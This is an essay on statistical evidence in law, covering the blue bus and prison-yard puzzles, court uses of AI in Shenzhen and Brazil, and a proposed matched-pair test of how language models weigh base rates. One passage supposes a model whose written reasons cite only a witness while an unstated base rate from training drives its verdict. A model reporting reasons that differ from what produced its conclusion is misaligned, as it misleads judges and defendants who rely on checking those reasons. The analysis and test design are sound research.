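Marcello Di Bello and Collin O'Neil make that inequality the basis of their objection to profile evidence in *Profile Evidence, Fairness, and the Risks of Mistaken Convictions* (2020). Innocent people who face similar charges have a right not to run unequal risks of wrongful conviction, and profile evidence increases the risk for those who fit the profile. Take two innocent men on trial for separate burglaries. Each has the same shoe size as the burglar, which makes his guilt 50 per cent probable, but only one has a criminal record. On the burglary figures that Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi use, his record raises the probability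 to nearly 99 per cent. Only 20 per cent of burglars have no record, compared with 99 per cent of the population, so for the other man the likelihood ratio is

0.20 / 0.99 ≈ 0.2,

which lowers the probability to about 17 per cent. A court with a threshold of 95 per cent would convict the first man and acquit the second, although both are innocent and the same coincidence brought both to trial.

Ignoring records would remove this inequality, but it would put innocent people without a record at greater risk of conviction. Suppose the other evidence were stronger and put the odds of guilt at 30 to 1 for each man, a probability of 97 per cent. A court that ignored records would convict both men, while one that considered them would acquit the man without a record, because his probability of guilt would fall to 86 per cent. Eyewitness errors are also unevenly spread, since people are generally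 worse at recognizing faces of a race other than their own. The argument is also about profiles, so it would have to be extended to protect Jones.

### The case that the rule is a mistake

Acquitting all hundred prisoners would free 99 guilty people to spare one innocent person, almost ten times as many as Blackstone was willing to accept. Jonathan Koehler and Daniel Shaviro argued in *Veridical Verdicts* (1990) that openly probabilistic evidence could make verdicts more accurate. Krauss presumes that courts should give all relevant evidence its due, and adds that the literature focuses on fairness to defendants and neglects the people they may have harmed. Courts sometimes give up good evidence. American courts exclude much of what the police obtain illegally, which the U.S. Supreme Court has called "drastic and socially costly" but justifies as a deterrent to police misconduct. Krauss finds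 no sufficient reason in theories of knowledge for giving up statistics, but does not try to weigh the practical arguments.

If all evidence rests on generalizations, as Schauer points out, the refusal seems arbitrary as well as harmful. The American judge Richard Posner wrote more bluntly that all evidence is probabilistic, and "statistical evidence merely explicitly so". Someone who would convict when a witness's testimony makes guilt 90 per cent probable, but would not convict Jones, cannot be acting only to protect the innocent from error.

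Cohen also complains that the rodeo could win against all 1,000 spectators, but Krauss notes that the civil standard already allows a high rate of error. If 1,000 unrelated claimants each proved their case to a probability of 0.501, courts would get 499 of the verdicts wrong on average. The rodeo case differs only in that the number of mistakes is known in advance. American courts have even tolerated verdicts that cannot all be right. According to Krauss, an Ohio prosecutor used the same evidence to try two men for a murder involving one fatal shot, and a federal appeals court found no violation of due process.

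The accuracy argument proves less than its defenders need. It shows that refusing to convict on statistics alone makes verdicts less accurate, but a rule that convicted everyone in the yard would also remove the prisoners' reason to stay out of the next attack. Accurate verdicts and crime prevention are different goals, and System B is attractive partly because the example leaves out how many crimes people commit under it.

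Ross tests the intuition against statistics by adding more of them. Blue Bus runs 75 per cent of the buses and Red Bus 25 per cent. Tyre marks at the scene match 90 per cent of Blue's buses and 5 per cent of Red's, and a hubcap found there matches 96 per cent of Blue's and 2 per cent of Red's. If the two features are independent within each fleet, the odds against Blue Bus are

(0.75 / 0.25) × (0.90 / 0.05) × (0.96 / 0.02) = 2,592 to 1.

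When the evidence is tyre marks and a hubcap, Ross thinks it is much harder to insist that Blue Bus should escape liability, although the evidence is still statistical. But the bus that caused the accident left the marks and the hubcap, so they are traces of the accident, like DNA at a crime scene, in a way that Blue Bus's share of the buses is not.

His Monopoly Bus example avoids this problem. One company runs the only regular service on the route, and camera records show that just 1 in 10,000 buses passing through the area is privately owned. Ross feels no reluctance to hold the company liable. He also cites a 1996 experiment by Edward Wright and colleagues, in which people's reluctance to rely on statistics largely disappeared at probabilities of 99.9 per cent. Both points make it harder to defend the view that a company's share of the buses can never be enough to hold it liable. The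 plaintiff in *Smith v. Rapid Transit* sued a company in a similar position and lost, but had no such count of the other buses.

### When refusing statistics wrongs the victim

Ross's main argument is that a person who is injured by negligence and gets no compensation is also a victim of injustice. Civil law treats a mistake against the claimant as about as bad as a mistake against the defendant. So when nobody can tell which of several parties caused the harm, a court cannot avoid injustice by dismissing the claim. In *Fairchild*, Lord Bingham accepted that making a negligent employer pay might be unjust, but thought this "heavily outweighed by the injustice of denying redress to a victim".

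In Ross's version of the bus case, Blue Bus runs 65 per cent of the buses and Red Bus 35 per cent. Dismissing the claim leaves the whole loss, n, uncorrected. If the court divides the damages by fleet share, Red Bus wrongly pays 0.35n when Blue caused the accident, and Blue Bus wrongly pays 0.65n when Red did. Both amounts are smaller than n. However, the same measure favours making Blue Bus pay everything in a single case. The expected amount that the wrong company pays is

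(0.65 × 0.35n) + (0.35 × 0.65n) = 0.455n

if the court divides the damages, but only 0.35n if Blue Bus pays them all. Dividing them is better over many accidents, for the same reason as in *Sindell*.

Ross also answers the objection that only one of the bus companies was negligent. He argues that two companies with similar safety standards expose the public to similar risks for each bus they run, and that which of them has the accident is largely luck. A company could escape liability by showing that it was more careful than its rival. Bus companies can also fit trackers to their vehicles, so they bear some responsibility when nobody can tell whose bus was involved. These replies support a new rule that companies know about in advance better than they support liability in a single lawsuit. A company that had no reason to install trackers before the accident could fairly object to paying for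 one it probably did not cause.

A public compensation fund might be fairer to everyone, but, as Ross says, courts cannot set one up. His argument applies only to civil law and does not justify convicting Jones.

American courts accept statistics in some claims over toxic substances. Sridharan (2025), in *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts*, cites the Texas Supreme Court, which saw a rational basis for asking whether a drug had more than doubled the risk. The trial judge in *Sienkiewicz* asked the same question about exposure. Claimants normally must also rule out other plausible causes, such as smoking. Sridharan argues that the causal, sensitivity and normic accounts cannot explain why courts accept this evidence but reject the fleet share. One difference is that the claimant took the defendant's drug, while only the fleet share connects Blue Bus with the injured driver.

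### What each position would ask of an AI assistant

Nesson's and Wasserman's views both imply that an AI assistant should never rest a finding about a person's conduct on a base rate. It would advise against convicting Jones no matter how large the yard was. Di Bello and O'Neil would also want it to leave a defendant's profile out of the calculation even when there was other evidence. Jorgensen's conditions are less absolute, but people would have to know in advance which traits the assistant counted against them. That would exclude a statistic that the assistant had learned in training and nobody had mentioned in court.

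Under Ross's position, and under the incentive argument as it applies to companies, the assistant could rely on base rates in some civil cases. It might recommend dividing damages by market share when several firms had been negligent and the victim could not have found out which of them caused the harm. It would have to take into account who was at fault and why the evidence was missing, as well as how likely each firm was to be responsible. Ross's doubt that statistical verdicts are common enough to affect behaviour would also be less justified if many courts used the same assistant and it relied on base rates in ordinary trials.

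The accuracy argument supports giving the court the probability, but it does not settle how the court should use it. Koehler and Shaviro wrote that whether courts should make more use of such evidence "depends on the value attached to specific policy concerns other than verdict accuracy". An assistant could leave those concerns to the judge. In Jones's case, it would report a probability of 0.99, explain that the figure came entirely from the number of attackers in the yard, and make no recommendation. This would work only if the judge did not treat 0.99 as a recommendation. A committed defender of the threshold view would instead have the assistant recommend a conviction.

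## Is an AI system's own conclusion merely statistical?

Courts already use AI on a large scale, mostly to prepare cases and write up decisions. The courts of Shenzhen, in southern China, have had their own language model since June 2024. It extracts the facts and the disputed points from the parties' documents, suggests questions for the judge to ask at the hearing, and drafts the reasoning of the judgment. The courts had used it in more than 600,000 cases by June 2026, according to *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (第一财经, 2026), an article from the business news outlet Yicai. The total had passed 700,000 by the end of August, and the system had helped draft 678,000 documents, according to *从辅助办案到数智原生* (吴, 2026), a newspaper report on the courts' own white paper.

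Officially, the system only assists. A judge first reaches a preliminary decision, the model drafts reasons for it, and the judge edits the draft. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that China's top judge, Zhang Jun, warned in March 2026 that relying on algorithms could compromise judicial fairness. Some Chinese tools are more directly involved in the decision. The University of Oxford's *China* lists a sentencing prediction system among the tools used in criminal justice, and notes that no dedicated legislation covers these tools.

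Brazilian judges each close more than 2,000 cases a year, and many have turned to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often on personal subscriptions. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025), in *JudgeGPT*, report that judges use these models to summarize files, check witness statements for inconsistencies and draft questions for witnesses. Several Brazilian courts have also built their own drafting tools. National rules from March 2025 forbid judges from asking a generative model what to decide, and ban predicting reoffending from personality traits or behavioural profiles. American courts have been more cautious, partly because of their experience with recidivism scores, which estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. Some judges and scholars have proposed consulting language models on what the words of a law ordinarily mean. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, object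 that applying legal terms always involves value judgements.

### Three places where statistics can enter

When the evidence in the file is itself a base rate, as in Jones's case, the classic problem of statistical proof arises for a model that helps the judge, just as it would for a human juror.

When assessing a person, a model may also rely on a group statistic, or base rate, that it learned in training and that nobody put in evidence, such as the burglary rate among young men with a record. The defence in *Collins* could at least attack the prosecutor's six probabilities because he had stated them in court, but nobody can challenge a base rate that appears nowhere in the file.

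The model's own method is statistical, because it draws its answers from regularities in its training text. This is true even when the case file contains only eyewitness testimony and the model applies no group statistics to the defendant. If the method alone made the model's conclusions merely statistical, every case would be affected, and better training would not help, because the regularities come from training.

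A model trained on legal textbooks might acquit Jones because the textbooks discuss his case, and still give unstated weight to another defendant's burglary record.

### True of many people like you

Chiao tries to explain why many people would still be uneasy about algorithms replacing judges even if the algorithms were fair, open and easy to understand. He traces the unease to what he calls the Powerful Intuition, that showing something is true of many people like you is very different from showing that it is true of you. A language model asked who first walked on the moon produces "Neil Armstrong" because those words are the most likely to follow in its training text. Chiao says the model's answer does not result from its standing in the right causal relation to the moon landing. An algorithm that judged a defendant would likewise compare him with past cases, and might miss that he was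 the exception.

The worry is more serious in law than elsewhere because legislatures make general rules and courts apply them to particular people. The state may punish Jones only if Jones broke the law. On this argument, a court that reasons from what other people did has not checked whether the state is entitled to punish him, no matter how often its verdicts are right.

Chiao thinks the intuition is real but gives it less weight than most people do. He starts from the claim that there is always some reason to prefer accurate verdicts, even when other values outweigh it. He then points out that judges generalize too. An algorithm might recommend keeping an arrested man in jail because of his age, his sex and the charge. A judge who studies the man's demeanour, work history and drug use also relies on generalizations about people with those features. The main difference may be that someone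 has tested the algorithm's generalizations against data. This is a good reply for bail, where the court assesses how risky the man is, but a weaker one for a trial, where it has to find out what he did.

His answer to the sensitivity account is that tracking the truth can mean doing well over many cases. Doctors judge a test by the share of sick people it detects and the share of healthy people it clears, and Chiao applies the same measures to the rule "convict everyone who was in the yard". The rule catches all 99 attackers. It clears none of the innocent prisoners, since there is only one and it convicts him. But suppose that the police had also suspected 9,900 innocent people in the town. The rule would then clear

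9,900 / 9,901 ≈ 99.99 per cent

of the innocent, which is better than most medical tests manage.

Chiao concedes that ruling out people whom nobody suspected does not count in a method's favor. In the usual version of the example, nobody suspects the townspeople, so the rule does not help separate the guilty from the innocent. That leaves the accuracy argument, which must still be weighed against the prisoners' incentives. Chiao replies that people also obey the law for moral and social reasons, so the loss of deterrence will matter more in some settings than in others.

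He also argues that the rule of law requires comparing cases, because courts must treat like cases alike. Judge Weinstein compared Shonubi with other Nigerian heroin smugglers at the same airport and ignored Shonubi's job as a toll collector. Lawyers also choose which similarities matter when they argue about which precedent a case most resembles. But a precedent helps a court decide how to treat someone who smuggled three kilograms of heroin, not whether Shonubi smuggled that much. The duty to treat like cases alike therefore supports using patterns to settle the law or the sentence more than to settle the facts.

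Learning from statistics does not make every later conclusion a conclusion about a group. A witness also learned to tell blue from red by seeing many coloured things, yet her report is about one bus. Even in the Armstrong example, the event is causally connected to the answer, since the landing caused the reports that ended up in the training text. With a case file the causal route is shorter. The bus was blue, the witness said so, her statement went into the file, and the model's answer depends on the file. If she had said "red", the same model with the same training would probably have given a different answer, while a conclusion that relied on the fleet share would not have changed. A statistical method's conclusion can therefore be sensitive to the facts of the case, as good evidence is, or insensitive to them, as a base rate is, depending on what the method responds to.

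### A recidivism score and a DNA match

Two American cases show how much the input matters. In *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023) compare a recidivism score with a DNA calculation. Both came from commercial statistical software whose makers keep its workings secret.

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of taking part in a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin, and he admitted only two lesser charges. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison, partly because a program called COMPAS rated him likely to reoffend. COMPAS bases its scores on 137 items from a person's criminal record and an interview. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to an individualized sentence. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed that the score predicted only how people with similar histories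 tend to behave, not "the specific likelihood that an individual offender will re-offend". It upheld the sentence because the judge had other information about Loomis.

Schmidt and colleagues apply Martin Smith's test of normic support, which asks whether, given the evidence, it would take a special explanation for the claim to be false. If a man with a high score never commits another crime, nothing needs explaining, because some people with high scores never do. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that a severe sentence resting on the score alone would be as unjust as a conviction resting on a base rate. They contrast the score with a mother's report that her son has for years been taking harder drugs and getting into more trouble. If the son suddenly stopped, people would want to know why, and might learn that he had turned to religion or met someone.

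The contrast is less clear than it looks. At sentencing the court asks how likely the man is to reoffend, and an estimate of high risk may be correct even if he does not. Schmidt and colleagues require support for the claim that he will reoffend, which is more than the court has to find. The mother's prediction also relies on a pattern, that people in a long decline usually keep declining, and a program could use her observations as input. Schmidt and colleagues allow that software might in principle make individualized predictions, so their objection is to the information COMPAS uses. It would apply equally to a human expert who used only that information.

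They also argue, without relying on normic support, that a convict who will get a high score whatever he does has no reason to try to become someone who would get a low one. This extends the incentive argument about verdicts to sentencing, and it is strongest against using features he cannot change, such as his age or where he grew up.

In the DNA case, *People v. Chubbs*, the police arrested Martell Chubbs in 2012 for a murder committed in California in 1977. Nothing connected him with it except a DNA match from a database. A program called TrueAllele calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable if the DNA was his than if it came from an unrelated Black person. Schmidt and colleagues start from about 800,000 Black men living in California at the time, each equally likely to be the source. The odds that Chubbs was the source are then

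(1.62 × 10¹⁸) × (1 / 800,000) ≈ 2 × 10¹²,

or about two trillion to one.

Schmidt and colleagues reject Smith's view that a match alone does not provide normic support. They argue that the match needs an explanation, and the best one is that Chubbs left the DNA. A single fact about Chubbs's DNA would then explain both the trace at the scene and the profile in the database, while the rival explanation requires a second man, a separate chain of events and an enormous coincidence. They say that if one explanation is much better than its rivals, it would be abnormal for it to be false, so the evidence does provide normic support.

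One could object that the coincidence is enormous only because the profile is rare, and that rarity is just a probability. The reply is that probabilities can make one explanation better than another without the explanation itself being only a probability. The same reasoning does not convict Jones, because his presence in the yard can be explained without assuming he is guilty. It also fails when the numbers are less extreme. If there were a 5 per cent chance that somebody else had left the DNA, the match would no longer count as individualized evidence on this account. The account leaves open where the line falls between 95 per cent and near certainty, which a court would need to know.

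The argument also depends heavily on the software being right, which Schmidt and colleagues assume. The laboratory that first analysed the trace had estimated that one Black person in 10,000 would match. With that figure, the odds that Chubbs was the source would be only

10,000 × (1 / 800,000) = 1/80,

a probability of about 1 per cent. The choice between the two calculations therefore decides the case, and the defence could not inspect the code behind the larger one. Nor did a jury ever rule on whether the match was enough, since Chubbs pleaded no contest, according to a news report that Schmidt and colleagues cite.

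Even so, the comparison partly addresses the worry about method. COMPAS and TrueAllele both calculate probabilities from population data, but TrueAllele applies them to DNA that somebody left at the scene, while COMPAS applies them to features that a person shares with others. A language model may do either, depending on what the case file contains and which parts of it the model uses.

### Predicting a decision and justifying one

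Some legal software, known as outcome predictors, estimates how a court will decide from features of the case, without assessing what the defendant did. *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making* (Bex and Prakken, 2021) describes one that correctly predicted 70 per cent of U.S. Supreme Court decisions from details such as the type of case and the lower court it came from. Others predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights from the wording of the case documents, with 75 to 80 per cent accuracy.

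Suppose a predictor has been right in 80 per cent of its tests and now predicts that a judge will convict. Bex and Prakken argue that the judge should not accept that 80 per cent of colleagues would convict this defendant. The figure comes from past cases, and it applies to future ones only if judges keep deciding on the same grounds, the mix of cases stays the same, and the predictor was right for the right reasons. Even then, it is a rate for a group of cases, and the judge knows far more about this case than that it belongs to the group.

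They compare the judge to someone drawing a ball from an urn that is 80 per cent red and 20 per cent blue. If that is all the person knows, red is the better bet. But if the red balls went in first, the blue ones went in on top, and nobody shook the urn, a ball taken from the top will almost certainly be blue. Similarly, a predictor might always be right about easy cases and usually wrong about hard ones. The judge has to study the case to find out which kind it is, and after that has little use for the prediction.

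A predictor's figure is thus also a base rate, but one about courts. It is further removed from the crime than the 99 per cent in the prison yard, which at least concerns who attacked the guard. As Bex and Prakken put it, "Correctly predicting a decision is not the same as predicting a correct decision." When a program detects skin cancer, a laboratory can check the result by examining the cells. A predictor of court decisions is marked right whenever it matches the court's decision, even if the court was mistaken. If judges in some district had wrongly convicted people because of their records, a perfect predictor would recommend more such convictions.

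Agreement between courts is also weak evidence of good decisions once they share a tool. Bex and Prakken note that if every judge followed the same predictor, its accuracy would rise to 100 per cent without any decision getting better. 吴 reports that in Shenzhen, the rate at which higher courts changed judgments or sent them back fell by 65 per cent. The drop may well reflect better judgments, and the white paper also credits other reforms. But the district courts and the court that hears their appeals use the same system, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if they worked separately.

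Bex and Prakken conclude that a prediction can help a judge only if it comes with a legal justification, and that the judge should then weigh the justification and ignore the prediction. Ignoring the prediction goes too far. A judge who is about to acquit and learns that a reliable system predicted a conviction has a reason to reread the file in case they missed something. If they find nothing they missed, the prediction is not a reason to convict.

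### When a model reads the file and gives reasons

A language model seems to provide what Bex and Prakken asked for. Given Jones's file, it can cite the guard's statement, apply the law on assault to it and explain its reasoning, and the judge can check each step. An outcome predictor that reports only "convict, 80 per cent" gives the judge no reasoning to check.

The difference is smaller if the model has mainly learned what judgments tend to look like. The Shenzhen system's training material included published judgments along with statutes and legal scholarship. A model trained this way could predict a conviction because the case resembles those that usually end in one, and write the reasons that usually accompany it.

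In Shenzhen's procedure, the judge decides before the model drafts the reasons, so those reasons cannot have produced the decision. Liu Zhuang, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong who has followed the system since its early days, worries about what he calls an echo of bias. A judge who has to write out the reasons may notice that they do not support the decision. A model removes that check if it selects facts and arranges them into an orderly argument for whatever the judge first thought. Liu told 第一财经 that there is not yet enough evidence to confirm this. If he is right, a judge who suspected a man of burglary because of his record might receive a draft that mentions only the matching shoe size, and the judgment would not show that the judge had relied on a base rate.

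A model that reaches its own conclusion can have the same fault, since the reasons it gives may not be what produced its answer. Sometimes this does not matter, because the soundness of a legal argument does not depend on who wrote it or why. If the model's reasons show that a statute does not apply, the judge can accept them without knowing how the model arrived at them.

Weighing evidence is different, because a reason can be true and relevant and still not be strong enough. Suppose that the other evidence leaves the odds of a man's guilt even, and that a witness identifies him with a likelihood ratio of 4. That makes his guilt 80 per cent probable. Suppose also that the model multiplies the odds by 5 because of his age and record, but mentions only the witness in its reasons. The odds are then

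4 × 5 × 1 = 20,

which is a probability of 95 per cent. The model reports that the witness was convincing and that guilt is proved. The judge confirms that the witness did identify the man and that the law is correctly stated, and finds no mistake. Yet the testimony supports only 80 per cent, and the rest comes from a base rate that nobody offered in evidence and the defence had no chance to dispute. To catch this, the judge would have to ask whether the stated reasons are enough by themselves, which means weighing the evidence again without the model.

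A case file can contain individualized evidence without the model's conclusion resting on it. The conclusion can be merely statistical even if the reasons given for it are not. The fault then lies in what influenced the conclusion, not in the use of a statistical program to produce it.

Human judges also give reasons that are not their real ones, sometimes without realizing it, and Chiao warns against holding algorithms to a standard that people fail to meet. Scale makes some difference, because a hidden base rate in a system could affect far more cases than one judge's prejudice. The average Shenzhen judge closed 744 cases in 2025, while the courts have used one system in more than 700,000. However, a court can rerun a model on the same file with the defendant's record removed, which it cannot do with a judge who has already read about the record.

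## How could one test whether a model respects the distinction?

Researchers could test a model by running it twice on the same case file with one fact changed. Psychologists have run similar experiments on people since 1992, giving mock jurors accounts of the same accident that differ only in the evidence. The method would need some changes for language models, because they have been trained on texts about the blue bus problem and because 200 answers from one model are not equivalent to verdicts from 200 jurors.

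### Mrs. Prob's dog

The psychologist Gary Wells published the original experiment in *Naked Statistical Evidence of Liability* (1992). Mock jurors read that a swerving bus killed Mrs. Prob's dog on a county road and drove on. Mrs. Prob was colour-blind, and only two companies, Blue Bus and Grey Bus, used the road. She sued Blue Bus. One group learned that Blue Bus accounted for 80 per cent of the traffic on the road. Another group learned that an attendant at a nearby weigh station had recorded a blue bus at about the right time, and that 20 per cent of such records were wrong. On average, both groups put the probability that a blue bus killed the dog at about 80 per cent, but only 8.2 per cent of the first group held the company liable, compared with 67.1 per cent of the second.

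Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, named this result the Wells effect. Mock jurors give equal probabilities for statistical and individualized evidence, but return far fewer adverse verdicts on the statistical kind. The verdict gap is the difference between the two rates of adverse verdicts, here 0.671 − 0.082, or about 0.59. Wells had told the jurors to apply the civil standard, so there should have been no gap if they had simply compared their probability with a threshold.

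Wells also tested a pair of cases about tyre tracks, described in *The Role of Mental Simulation in Causal Decision Making* (Niedermeier, 1999). In one version, an official compared the tracks with all ten buses of each company and found that they matched eight blue buses and two grey ones. In the other, he used a technique that is right 80 per cent of the time and testified that he believed a blue bus had killed the dog. Jurors again put the probability that a blue bus was responsible near 80 per cent in both versions, but fewer than 20 per cent ruled against Blue Bus in the first, compared with nearly 70 per cent in the second.

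This pair shows that the jurors did not draw quite the same line as courts and philosophers. The bus that hit the dog left the tyre tracks, so on Thomson's causal account the tracks are individualized evidence, even though they fit ten different buses, but the jurors treated them much like a share of the traffic. A test for models should therefore use the traffic share as its statistical case, and could add the tyre tracks as a separate, less clear-cut case.

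### Why the jurors held back

Wells attributed the gap to what he called fact-to-evidence reasoning. He proposed that evidence affects a juror's verdict only if the juror's view of that evidence depends on whether they suppose the defendant did it. If a grey bus killed the dog, the attendant's record was wrong, but Blue Bus still had 80 per cent of the traffic. The idea is close to sensitivity, but it describes how jurors think rather than setting a condition for knowledge.

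Niedermeier and two colleagues found more support for a different explanation, called ease of simulation, which says that jurors are reluctant to find against a defendant when they can easily imagine that somebody else did it. With the original tyre tracks, a juror can picture either of two grey buses hitting the dog. The experimenters rewrote the evidence so that the tracks partly matched one blue bus and one grey bus, with an 80 per cent chance that the blue one was responsible. Jurors still put the probability at about 80 per cent, but the share who held Blue Bus liable rose from 25 to 47 per cent. In another experiment, the defence lawyer suggested that an innocent bus might have driven over the scene later and left its own tracks. The official agreed that this was possible but had seen no sign of it. Jurors who read this exchange were much less willing to rule against Blue Bus, although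 their probability estimates did not change.

The same researchers ruled out a simpler explanation, that people prefer to rely on another person's judgement. Tripp (2010) reports in *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* that jurors accepted a computer program's conclusion about the bus as readily as a human witness's. This finding matters if a model's conclusions are going to reach courts.

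Some of the evidence for ease of simulation is weak. In Niedermeier's first experiment, half of the 72 students read an explanation of how a passing vehicle can obscure tracks. Of these, 24 per cent ruled against Blue Bus, compared with 39 per cent of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanation also lowered their average estimate of the probability that Blue Bus was responsible from 70 to 62 per cent, so it did more than help them imagine another culprit. The gap was larger in a second experiment, with 87 students, where 21 per cent ruled against Blue Bus on the original tyre-track evidence and 64 per cent did so on the partial match. When students had to consider Grey Bus's liability first, the rates were 40 and 54 per cent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

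*Disjunction Between Probability and Verdict in Juror Decision Making* (Arkes, Shoots-Reinhard and Mayes, 2012) reports five experiments and concludes that probability is only one of several influences on a verdict. The experiments reproduced the Wells effect, and a later one found that a base rate and information about a witness's reliability led to very similar probabilities but radically different verdicts. Adding a witness whose evidence was worthless also changed verdicts without changing the probability that Blue Bus was responsible. Jurors who agreed that it is unfair to blame the company without proof that its bus hit the dog were much more likely to find in its favour. That looks like a moral objection to statistical verdicts, although some jurors may have agreed with the statement because it justified the verdict they had chosen.

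People may also distrust inference in general. Zamir, Ritov and Teichman (2014), in *Seeing is Believing*, report four experiments in which people were reluctant to base liability on indirect evidence even after controlling for whether it was statistical. They call this an anti-inference bias, and *New Evidence About Circumstantial Evidence* reports seven more experiments on it. Heller (2006), in *The Cognitive Psychology of Circumstantial Evidence*, argues that criminal juries undervalue DNA and fingerprints because such evidence leaves them free to imagine an innocent explanation. If either is right, some of the Wells effect reflects a reluctance that courts do not share, since they regularly accept DNA evidence.

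Some jurors may also misunderstand the standard of proof. In Tripp's experiment, 38 of 152 students failed a one-question quiz on the meaning of "preponderance of the evidence" immediately after reading the definition. Tripp excluded them, along with 22 who failed a memory task. Of the remaining 92 students, 44 per cent of those who read about the weigh station found Blue Bus liable, compared with 24 per cent of those who read about the tyre tracks. These figures combine two versions of the evidence, one giving an 80 per cent probability that Blue Bus was responsible and the other 40 per cent. The groups were small, but the result suggests that confusion about the standard does not fully explain the difference.

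The human results provide a method but not a set of correct answers, since a model that reproduced them exactly would also change its verdict because of a worthless witness.

### Writing a matched pair

The standard stories are not as well matched as they look. *Visualizing Probabilistic Proof* (2015) points out that the usual blue bus example gives too little information for a Bayesian inference. The weigh-station story has a similar gap. As Tripp reproduces it, the attendant mislabels 20 per cent of the buses of each colour, but the story leaves out how many buses each company runs. If Blue Bus ran 90 per cent of them, the odds that the recorded bus was blue would be

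(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.9 / 0.1) = 36 to 1,

a probability of 97 per cent. If Blue Bus ran 10 per cent, the probability would be only 31 per cent. Jurors who answered 80 per cent either assumed equal fleets or did not think about the fleets at all. Another bus could also have passed between the weigh station and the dog. A model that noticed these gaps might give a lower probability for good reasons, and an experimenter would misread the answer.

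An invented example shows how to close the gaps. A delivery drone falls through the roof of a greenhouse. Only two firms, Kestrel and Marlin, fly over the village, and their drones are equally likely to fail on any flight. The owner of the greenhouse sues Kestrel for negligent maintenance, and the only dispute is whose drone it was. In the base-rate version, Kestrel makes 80 per cent of the flights, and a neighbour saw the drone fall but could not make out its markings. In the witness version, each firm makes half the flights, and the neighbour testifies that the drone had Kestrel's markings. In tests in the same light, he identified a drone's owner correctly 80 per cent of the time, whichever firm it belonged to. As with the matched buses, the probability that Kestrel is responsible is exactly 0.8 in both versions. Both also include a neighbour and a traffic figure, so the mere presence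 of either cannot explain a difference in verdicts.

The experimenter should ask for the probability and the verdict in separate conversations. A model that has just written "0.8" may treat the verdict as a comparison of 0.8 with 0.5, and a model that has just refused to find Kestrel liable may lower its probability to match that verdict. Niedermeier's students gave their verdicts first, while Tripp reversed the order for some participants. Unlike people, a model in a new conversation has no record of its first answer. In a third set of runs, the experimenter could ask both questions together to measure how much the first answer affects the second.

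The prompt also has to state the standard of proof without deciding the issue. Tripp told students to rule for a side if "more than 50% of the evidence" favoured it. A prompt that defined the civil standard as a probability above 0.5 would come even closer to telling the model to follow the threshold view, and a verdict against the defendant would then show only that the model had followed the instruction. It is better to name the standard or use the words a judge in that court would use, and to test the numerical definition separately.

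### Four patterns of answer

The test also needs a case in which courts accept statistical evidence, because two versions cannot distinguish every kind of behaviour that matters. For example, the burglar's blood on a broken window might match the defendant's DNA profile, which is so rare that almost certainly nobody else has it. The table shows four possible patterns of results.

| Pattern | Probability from the base rate | Verdict on the base rate | Verdict on the witness | Verdict on the DNA match |
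|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold view | 0.8 | Usually liable | Usually liable | Usually guilty |
| Respects the distinction | 0.8 | Rarely liable | Usually liable | Usually guilty |
| Base-rate neglect | Well below 0.8 | Rarely liable | Usually liable | Usually guilty |
| Overcorrection | 0.8 | Rarely liable | Varies | Rarely guilty |

A model that follows the threshold view gives the same verdict in both versions, because each makes Kestrel's liability 80 per cent probable. A model that respects the distinction also puts the probability at 80 per cent in both, but finds for Kestrel when its share of flights is the only evidence.

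Base-rate neglect can produce exactly the same verdicts. A model that ignores the flight share is left with two firms and no reason to favour either, so it may put the probability at 0.5 and find for Kestrel because the owner has not met the standard. Its verdict would be the one most courts give, but it would have reached that verdict through an error about probability. This is the main reason to ask for the probability at all. A further version can confirm the diagnosis. Suppose Kestrel makes only 20 per cent of the flights and the same witness names it. The odds are then

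(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.2 / 0.8) = 1,

a probability of 0.5. A model that neglects base rates will still answer 0.8.

An overcorrecting model rejects evidence because it is numerical. It refuses to convict on the DNA match, and it may also reject the neighbour's testimony because the file gives his accuracy as a percentage. Martin Smith would also refuse to convict on a match alone, so that refusal does not prove that a model has overcorrected. There is stronger evidence of overcorrection if the model still refuses when there is other evidence against the defendant, as there was in *Nelson*, or if it accepts the neighbour's testimony only when nobody has measured his accuracy.

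A model's answers may fall between these patterns. It might put the probability at 0.7 in one version and 0.8 in the other, so that both the probability and the kind of evidence contributed to the verdict gap. To separate the two effects, the experimenter can vary the figures, for example using 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.999, and compare verdicts on the two kinds of evidence where the model's own probabilities match. The low end tests whether the model believes witnesses regardless of their reliability, because the owner should not win on the word of a neighbour who is right only 40 per cent of the time. At the high end, the model's reluctance to rely on statistics alone may disappear, as it largely did among participants in Edward Wright's experiment.

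Another useful version uses the worthless witness from Arkes and colleagues. Kestrel again makes 80 per cent of the flights, but now the neighbour names Kestrel and then admits under cross-examination that he was indoors at the time. The probability is still 0.8 and still comes entirely from the flight share. If the model now finds Kestrel liable, it has responded, as the human jurors did, to the form of the testimony rather than to whether anything connects Kestrel with this drone.

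### What 200 answers are worth

Suppose, to use invented figures, that an experimenter runs each version of the drone case 200 times. The model finds Kestrel liable in 70 per cent of the runs with the witness and in 20 per cent of the runs with the flight share. The verdict gap is 0.50. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary if someone repeated the experiment, is

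√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 200) ≈ 0.043.

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 0.42 to 0.58. The model's result looks far more precise than the gap between 21 and 64 per cent in Niedermeier's second experiment, which had only 19 and 11 students in those groups. The same formula gives that gap a standard error of about 0.17.

That precision is misleading, because the 200 runs are repeated answers to one question by one model. More runs would only measure more exactly how this model responds to this text. Most language models have a setting that controls how random their answers are. If the experimenter turned it down until the model gave the same answer every time, the formula would yield a standard error of zero, but the runs still wouldn't show how the model treats a different base rate in a different dispute.

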